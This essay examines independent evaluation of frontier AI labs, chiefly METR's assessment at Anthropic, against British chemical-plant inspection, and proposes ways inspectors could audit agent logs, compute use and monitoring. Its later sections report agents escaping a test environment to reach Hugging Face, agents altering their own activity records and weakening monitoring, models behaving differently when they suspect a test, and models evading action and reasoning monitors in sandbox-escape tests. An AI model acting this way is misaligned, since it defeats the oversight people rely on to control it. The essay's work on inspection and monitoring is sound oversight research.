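According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning those models write out before answering, and see non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then chose which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over METR's text. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted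 otherwise.

In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR found that a human expert could disable or fool Anthropic's monitoring of its agents with modest effort, but that current models would find this very hard.

"Current" meant the models of early 2026. OpenAI took part in the pilot, and four months after the assessment ended, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion does not prove the assessment wrong, because METR may never have tested the research model mainly responsible.

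METR also depends on the companies for more than permission. They have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for AI use, as METR acknowledges. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

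HSE inspectors may also know a plant's managers well, but the managers cannot refuse them entry over a harsh report. METR noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company that refused to join the pilot, or left before publication, would have had no legal duty to tell anyone why.

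### The proposal to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators at every frontier developer. They would check whether the developer was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

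Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI has already given outsiders access for a narrower purpose. METR's *Updates* include a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. At a chemical site, an inspector would have to return after an important breach to check that it had been fixed.

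On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It was in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which had suffered from another developer's escaped agents. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

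The team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. They could use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese article on the arrangement (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic could not veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it could require them to redact certain sensitive information.

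Gyges had already dismissed the idea in September. He argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The first two objections are about the expertise and independence of inspectors generally. He is right about authority, which makes the comparison with bank supervisors weak, because supervisors have legal powers. But evaluators without authority can still find and publish things that a company has not told the public, and METR did so within two months.

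### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest assessment at Anthropic began before Amodei made his proposal. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

According to Bot Mutiny, the evaluation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The evaluators interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

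Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list of what it saw at Anthropic. The list includes measurements from pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it later improves by having its attempts scored. METR also saw how much computing power Anthropic used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

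The access still had limits. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked nor was allowed to try the unreleased models itself. This is like an inspector at a chemical plant reading the gauges and the laboratory's results without taking a sample.

Anthropic had also agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but it dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was using its computing power in line with its chief executive's calls for a slower pace. METR could disclose that the check had not happened, but could not require it.

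Assuming a 40-hour week, METR's staff spent about 1,100 hours on the assessment, nearly five times the 225 hours assumed earlier for a yearly visit by three inspectors. At HSE's hourly rate, that time would have cost about £240,000. METR spent all of it on one subject, the speed of research, and did not systematically check the company's security or its agents' permissions. To understand several subjects this well, an authority would need many more staff or have to take the subjects in turn, as HSE does with its priority topics.

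### How much faster Anthropic's models were improving

METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Recent growth compared with the earlier rate |
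|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that the rate had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true increase were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The result was lower when METR included other developers, and it offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or other developers might have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

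METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but described this estimate as substantially uncertain. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon.

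The assessment covers well-specified tasks that a computer can score automatically, and METR does not know how closely progress on them tracks progress on messier work. Anthropic's models are also reaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. The assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but much weaker evidence of by how much.

Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. Brinsa highlights the usefulness of knowing the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. That date let METR place a model on the timeline even if the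 company never released it. An inspection law could require developers to record it for every model, which would take very little effort.

### Reading reports and working inside

METR had also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, mostly by reading them and asking for further material. In May 2026 it reviewed the automated research part of the company's February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

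Many of the problems were in a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all of it alone.

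METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that the model could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one of those fields in the months since its release. The lack of public reports is evidence only if people outside the company can use the model. For an unreleased research agent, METR would have had only its own tests, if the company allowed them, and whatever the company chose to provide.

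The February report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including internal evaluations and monitoring. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

A careful reader can therefore find bad reasoning, missing arguments and a counting error from outside the company. In May, METR could only point out that Anthropic had not considered whether AI might be speeding up its research without fully automating it. The objection was a good one, since by November METR had concluded that this was happening. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how large the speedup was.

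Those data allowed METR to check Anthropic's next risk report, from August. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

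Anthropic's published number was correct, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses a factor of 2 in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks it already had.

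In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months later. The Seveso directive gives an authority about that long to send its conclusions to a chemical operator, but it is a long time for a company that improves its models this quickly.

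An official with the right to demand Anthropic's private report could discover that it differed from the public one without working inside the company. METR had already received redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier risk report in 2025. Working inside the company also let METR see the measurements behind the private report and talk with the researchers who could explain them.

METR's March 2026 exercise at Anthropic is a better argument for working on site. An employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the company's monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this revealed several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have described them in a document if it did not know about them, just as the operator of a hazardous site could not have described a safety valve that stuck shut after the operator wrote the safety report.

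### Who may see the redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. Those it could not discuss include important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

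METR found no shortage of computing power, data or anything else that was holding back Anthropic's progress, so the acceleration could continue or grow. This may be METR's most worrying finding, and outsiders can hardly check it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some matters. A second group of experts might have read the same evidence differently.

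Anthropic had redacted nothing from a slightly earlier METR review, although it had greater power to do so. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review fell under older terms, which would have let the company veto it entirely. They worked only from the internal August report, and after Anthropic commented they made minor changes but kept their conclusions. The later assessment had better terms, but the resulting document was no more open, probably because METR had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

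Anthropic said that it redacted confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In its October announcement, it had also said that malicious actors could use some information about its safety work, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, were commercially sensitive. METR replied that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

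Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If a research method has doubled one company's rate of progress, publishing it would probably speed up the others, and people worried about the pace of AI want the opposite. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction without seeing the redacted text.

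On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to hand over METR's full assessment within a week or explain each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland repeated that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White also accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

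Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that it did not extend to a committee that would read it privately. Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic explained why competitors should not see the evidence, but not why a parliamentary committee should not.

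Anthropic's remaining argument is the risk of a leak, which grows with every copy. METR, which handles several companies' secrets, reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The committee could reduce the risk by reading the assessment at Anthropic's London office instead of taking a copy.

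Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would make the request legally binding, but only for one investigation.

### What a legal power would change

A power like the one in section 20 would have dealt with several of METR's difficulties. An inspector could have required the records showing how Anthropic divided its computing power, and the company could not have dropped the subject partway through. The authority could have examined every frontier developer, including any that would not have volunteered. Its staff could have criticised a company without worrying about losing access, and could have returned to check whether OpenAI had fixed its monitoring.

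A legal power could also let public officials read the unredacted assessment and ask other experts, bound by the same duty of secrecy, to repeat the analysis. Officials might also compare Anthropic's evidence with evidence from other developers, which METR could not do from Anthropic's data alone. If Anthropic's progress had doubled because of a method that its competitors also used, the government would want to know.

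A government authority inspecting AI labs would have to protect trade secrets, so the public would still not see most of the redacted evidence. HSE does not automatically publish its inspection reports, so people living near a chlorine plant also rely on its judgement. METR published much more about Anthropic than a neighbour usually learns from a COMAH inspection. The neighbour has more reason to trust HSE, though, because HSE can demand the evidence it needs and stop the plant from operating. An authority that saw secret evidence but could not act on it would give the public little more than METR does now.

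A legal power to inspect would also not settle what the evidence means. METR had a great deal of data but could not tell whether the true acceleration was nearer 1.3 or 3. An inspector with a warrant would face the same saturated benchmarks and difficulty in separating AI's contribution from other changes. The inspector could order the company to keep better records from then on, such as which research tasks its agents had done, but could not recover measurements that nobody had made.

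Compulsory inspection might make some things harder to learn. Anthropic invited METR, and Anthropic's researchers seem to have spoken fairly freely about what AI could and could not yet do in their work. They might say less to an official whose report could lead to an order or a fine, and the company's lawyers would probably prepare them first. A rule like the British one on compelled answers would protect the employees, but the company would still have reason to be careful.

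A government could keep evaluators like METR in the labs and give a public authority the right to see everything the evaluators see. The evaluators would continue to ask researchers for explanations, and the authority would use its powers when a company refused a request, ended an arrangement early or redacted important evidence. Evaluators would also need a legal right to report such refusals to the authority, because a confidentiality agreement could otherwise prevent it.

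## How inspectors could examine internal models and research agents

A refinery has thousands of valves, alarms and procedures, and an inspector who has a few days on site cannot check them all. British inspectors therefore choose one safeguard that the operator relies on and follow it from the paperwork to the people who carry it out. They use what they find to judge the management behind it. Most of this method would also work at an AI developer.

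### Following one task through a plant

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspection of Competence Management Systems at COMAH Establishments*, a guide for inspections between 2012 and 2015, sets out the method step by step. It covers competence, meaning whether staff can do safety-critical work reliably. The authority chose this topic after a review of leaks and spills in the chemicals sector found that human error was by far the most frequent cause.

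The inspector starts with an accident scenario from the safety report, usually one that could kill many people or reach beyond the site. One example in the guide is overfilling a sphere of liquefied petroleum gas. The inspector then picks a task that could cause that accident or make it worse if done wrongly, such as maintaining the device that prevents overfilling.

On site, the inspector reads the written procedure and watches someone do the task, which the authority calls a walk-through. If nobody can do the task that day, a worker imitates it closely or talks the inspector through it. In a simple inspection, the inspector does not ask for documents beforehand, because the aim is to see how staff normally work. The inspector then judges whether:

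- the worker meets the standard of competence that the company has set for the task
- the worker understands the task and its importance in preventing an accident
- the work follows the written procedure, if there is one
- the design of the plant makes the procedure possible to follow
- the worker has enough time and other resources
- the company checks effectively that staff do the task properly.

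The score runs from 10 (exemplary) to 60 (unacceptable). At 20 the operator receives advice, at 30 it must confirm in writing what it will improve and by when, and from 40 the inspector considers formal enforcement. A simple inspection takes one or two days, including preparation and the write-up. If it exposes serious failings in how the operator manages competence, a second inspection of three to five days follows. Inspectors may then interview people from trainees to senior managers and read training records and audits.

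If one competent person does one critical task well, the authority assumes that the system behind that person works, and takes no further action under the programme. That is a lot to infer from one task, and it is reasonable only because the inspectors choose the task.

The choice of topic matters as much as the choice of task. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments* (2016) replaced a narrower guide after a new review of incidents found that many underlying causes, such as poor procedures and badly designed plant, were more common than failings in competence management. The authority had spent three years on competence management, which was a real problem but not the most common one. An AI authority would have far fewer past incidents to guide its choice, so it should expect to change topics more often.

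Under the 2016 guide, inspectors also make an unrated "scoping visit" to sites where nobody has examined human factors. The first inspection of any AI developer should probably be unrated too, since the inspectors would be learning what to look for.

### Following one safeguard through a lab

At an AI developer, the inspector could start with the scenario in which an agent leaves its test environment. If the company stated in its risk report that an engineer must approve every new permission for a research agent, the inspector would pick a recent approval, read the company's rule and ask the engineer who gave the approval to work through a similar request.

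The six criteria transfer easily to an engineer approving an agent's permissions. The inspector would check whether the engineer knows what the permission would let the agent do, and whether the approval screen shows enough information to decide. An engineer who receives 200 requests an hour does not have enough time, whatever the procedure requires. The inspector would then check that the agent's actual settings match the approval, and that somebody reviews a share of these decisions afterwards.

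Inspectors can also use the 2016 guide to choose which safeguard to examine. The COMAH Competent Authority gives special attention to maintenance and testing, because a mistake there can leave a fault in a safety device that nobody notices until the device has to work. An agent that edits a company's monitoring software is doing this kind of maintenance, so inspectors should look early at any work agents do to change safeguards.

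The COMAH Competent Authority defines a critical task as something a person does, and excludes automated activities. In a lab, an AI model may approve a request or monitor an agent, which leaves no worker to observe or interview. HSE has some experience of inspecting automated safeguards. In March 2017 it published guidance on the cyber security of industrial control systems, the computers that run a plant, and it has since reported on trial inspections. But HSE says that, for COMAH purposes, this topic does not include protecting information on corporate networks. An AI developer's models and research are that kind of information, so the guidance would need to be extended considerably.

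Inspectors can test an automated safeguard directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes instructing a model to sabotage research inside a controlled copy of the company's systems, then measuring what percentage of its attempts the company's monitoring detects. This test would not show whether the model would attempt sabotage without the instruction, and a controlled copy is less realistic than the company's actual systems. But the test would give inspectors a detection rate to compare with the company's claims, which they could not get from a walk-through of an automated system.

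### Eight things to examine

An inspector following a safeguard through a lab would need several kinds of record and would want to check each against something a different team or company produced.

| What to examine | What to look for | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of internal models | Every version in use, including unreleased and "helpful-only" ones | Stored model files and computing records |
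| Agents' permissions | Actions that agents may take without human approval | Actual settings on the company's systems |
| Activity logs | What agents did and what the monitoring flagged | Network records and lists of computing jobs |
| Compute use | Shares used for training, research agents and customers | Cloud suppliers' bills |
| Training changes | New data, methods or rewards since the last visit | Code history and test results before and after |
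| Incident records | Misbehaviour, near misses and the response to them | Activity logs and security alerts |
| Approval decisions | Who allowed a training run or internal use, and on what evidence | Dates of the tests they relied on |
| Staff interviews | How people work when they are busy | All of the above |

The inventory comes first because a company can pass an inspection of the wrong model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this mistake "portfolio blindness". A developer has many models and versions, and its public product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. They also warn of "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but someone adds a tool or loosens a filter, so the auditors' conclusion no longer applies.

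Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects human oversight. Several would give inspectors a starting point. One of the easier measures is a list of the actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, although a company would have to collect this information from every team and keep it up to date. Companies could also record how they divide their compute, but they would first need systems that classify each use. A shift towards running models internally might mean that agents are doing more of the research.

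Approval decisions are harder to measure. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff, each time the company makes a high-stakes decision, whether an AI system proposed the options, analysed the evidence or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Researchers might understate the AI's role to protect their reputations. An inspector could check a few answers by reading the drafts and messages behind the decision.

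Another of their measures is the share of AI-produced work, such as code, that has defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. This would show whether human review helps. They also propose counting incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the company's research, but the count could be much too low because AI systems may evade detection.

Chan and colleagues point out that agents produce extensive logs of what they do, which can make their work easier to check than a person's. An agent can leave a record of every command it ran, which gives an inspector more to examine than the signed form a refinery technician leaves.

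### Levels of access and levels of confidence

Inspectors need much less access to read a permission list than to find out what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It then defines three overall levels of access.

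At AL1, or "black-box" access, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but not see inside it, and the company tells them little else. This might be enough for a minor update. At AL2, or "grey-box" access, they can see some of the model's internal workings, train it further on their own data, and get substantial information about the company's tests and safeguards. At AL3, or "white-box" access, they can examine and change the model's internal states and get comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for very large advances in capability, or when a decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

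One kind of access cannot fully replace another. A hidden behaviour trained into a model may be very hard to find from its answers alone, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Time can also limit what evaluators find. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems.

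These levels concern tests of a model. Brundage and colleagues also use four AI Assurance Levels to rate how much confidence an audit of a company can justify.

| Level | Duration | Typical work | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Question models, read selected documents | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from policy | $300,000–600,000 |
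| AAL-2 | Months | Sample logs, repeat some company tests, interview staff | Problems outside the sample; determined concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Examine any system, monitor continuously | Very sophisticated deception; tampering with hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Verify hardware and logs, inspect without warning | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

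The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments. In eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR obtained much of the information that AAL-2 requires, though it did not test the unreleased models.

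A COMAH inspection is hard to place on this scale. The inspector's right to examine anything on the site resembles AAL-3, but two days spent on one task justify far less confidence than AAL-3 requires. If a legislature gave AI inspectors strong powers but little time, their conclusions would only reach AAL-1, even though they were entitled to AAL-3 access.

### Testing a claim about misbehaviour

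Suppose a developer states in its risk report that its research agents seriously misbehave in fewer than one session in 1,000, and that its logs record this misbehaviour. A session is one agent's work on one task. The inspector and the developer would first have to agree on what counts as serious, for example an agent using a password without permission.

The inspector could test the first part of the claim by reading sessions chosen at random. If a share *p* of all sessions contains serious misbehaviour, the chance that one random session is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a probability *c* of finding at least one case, the inspector needs a sample of

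n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95 per cent chance of finding a case at a rate of one in 1,000, *c* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.001, so *n* is 2,995. At three minutes each, reading them takes about 150 hours, two-thirds of the 225 hours assumed earlier for a yearly visit.

If the inspector reads all 2,995 sessions and finds nothing, the claim has passed a fairly demanding test, since a true rate of one in 1,000 or more would have produced at least one case 95 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the inspector recognises every case. An inspector who spots only half of them would need to read 5,990 sessions for the same assurance, because detectable cases would be half as common.

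| True rate | Cases the reader spots | Sessions needed | Hours at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 299 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 2,995 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | 5,990 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | All | 299,572 | 15,000 |

An authority could find out how many cases its readers miss by including sessions with known misbehaviour among those they review. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, did something similar with an automated monitor for detecting cheating in its tests. It checked the monitor against cases people had identified by hand, and still treated the monitor's counts as minimums.

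Reading the sessions in the last row of the table would take one inspector more than nine years, so inspectors looking for very rare misbehaviour would have to rely on software to read most of the logs. Three minutes a session is optimistic, because an agent may work for many hours on one task.

Misbehaviour can also be rare and still do serious harm. If one session in 1,000 involved a serious case, a developer whose agents complete 10 million sessions a year would have 10,000 such cases. A disaster might also involve very few sessions. If an intrusion took 50 of the 10 million, a random sample of 2,995 would have a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of them. Inspectors should therefore also read sessions that look dangerous, such as those in which agents had broad permissions or set off a security alert. They would need to keep this sample separate from the random one, because it cannot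 be used to estimate how common misbehaviour is overall.

#### When the company chooses the sample

The formula works only if every session has the same chance of selection. If 10,000 of the 10 million sessions contain misbehaviour, the company still has 9,990,000 clean ones. It could hand over 2,995 of those without forging anything, which would cut the inspector's chance of finding a case from 95 per cent to zero, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not raise it.

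An honest company could cause the same problem by accident. It might leave out sessions that crashed or ran in test environments because it didn't consider them "real" work. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they broke out and reached Hugging Face. The company should therefore first give the authority a complete numbered list of sessions. The inspector would then draw random numbers and fetch the chosen sessions directly from the company's storage.

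#### Checking that the logs are complete

The second part of the claim needs a different test, because a sample of logs cannot reveal a session that nobody logged. The inspector would pick jobs at random from a separate record, such as the list of jobs that ran on the company's computers, and look for the matching logs. If 1 per cent of the jobs had no log, a sample of 299 jobs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

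Agents might also tamper with the logs. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases. A developer should store logs where its agents cannot change them, and an inspector can check this in the permission settings in a few minutes.

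If the inspector finds serious misbehaviour, the next step is to check whether the company's incident records include it. One case in 2,995 sessions would not disprove a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. But if the company had the evidence in its logs and never noticed it, its monitoring would be at fault, and that matters more than the exact rate.

### Models that suspect a test

Inspectors could also test a model directly, but it may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Chan and colleagues warn that such tests could underestimate how badly a model would behave in practice. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

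Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. However, the 96 per cent figure does not mean that nearly every result was misleading, since a model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does.

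The best way to deal with models that behave differently when they suspect a test is to rely more on records of ordinary work. An inspector who reads March's sessions in December sees what agents did before anyone had chosen those sessions for inspection. This only partly solves the problem, because a model may also suspect a test during real work. If it always did, and always behaved well for that reason, the company's safety would depend on the model never becoming confident that nobody was watching.

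At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is deliberately performing badly. They also want test environments that the company cannot observe.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, has been one of the easiest ways to find out what an agent was trying to do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over this text as reassuring. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

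The November study looked at how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they can control what they write. Models that learn to predict text better in pretraining are also better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes, and so can training on text that other models produced. OpenAI's researchers describe both abilities as imperfect guides to how easily people can monitor a model.

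AISI has found a similar trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the tests. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

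Records of agents' actions alone may not be enough for an inspector to detect misbehaviour. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by telling models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

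These results are worse for automated monitoring than for inspection. A monitor has to decide quickly whether to stop an agent. An inspector who comes later can compare the agent's actions with their effects, such as changed files or connections to the internet, and can ask staff whether they requested those actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is difficult to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

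Inspectors could also treat readable reasoning as a safeguard that wears out. A developer would measure how easily people can monitor its models before and after each major change in training, and report any decline. An inspector who found a corroded relief valve at a chemical plant would expect the company to replace it or lower the pressure. Likewise, a developer whose new model was harder to monitor would have to add another safeguard or allow the model to do less.

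Inspectors would have no settled standard for rating such measurements. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI plans to develop better practice with the companies and does not seek to impose requirements on them, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). For now, an authority could at least compare each developer's models with that developer's previous ones.

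### Many data centres and many copies

An inspector at a developer's headquarters may be thousands of miles from the computers that run its models. Some versions may be on computers that the developer doesn't control. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes transfer customised models to a customer's data centre.

Visiting every building would take a long time and reveal little, because rows of identical machines look the same whatever they are running. A more promising method is "compute accounting", in which the inspector adds up the computing power the developer bought or owned and subtracts every use documented in its records. Suppose a developer had 100 million chip-hours in a year and can document 94 million. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing 6 million chip-hours come to about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is almost enough to train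 a model at the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so the inspector would want an explanation.

The gap might have an innocent cause, such as idle machines or failed jobs that nobody labelled. Brundage and colleagues accept that this kind of accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower assurance levels will probably have to trust the company's figures. The accounting also cannot reveal computers the inspector doesn't know about, so an authority would need records from cloud companies and chip suppliers.

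Copied weights are a harder problem because copying leaves the original in place. Inspectors can confirm that the model in front of them is the one the company uses, but this doesn't show that no other copy exists. For a file, they can compare its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if the contents do. For a running model, they can compare statistical patterns in its answers.

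Inspectors can therefore check how the weights are protected, but cannot count the copies. They would examine who has permission to read the files, look for unusually large transfers and ask security staff about past alerts. For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers who reveal theft or hidden computing power. This is sensible because an employee could tell inspectors about a secret copy that no technical check would find.

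### When the inspectors become a security risk

Each additional person with access to a lab's secrets increases the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators might leak a company's methods or information about weaknesses in its safeguards, and that a malicious evaluator could use a "helpful-only" model to plan a cyberattack. They add that even an honest evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

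Government testers can also cause accidents. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design, and could resume most of its work. An inspection authority could avoid much of this danger by mainly reading records. It should run live tests only when records are not enough, and never with an open internet connection.

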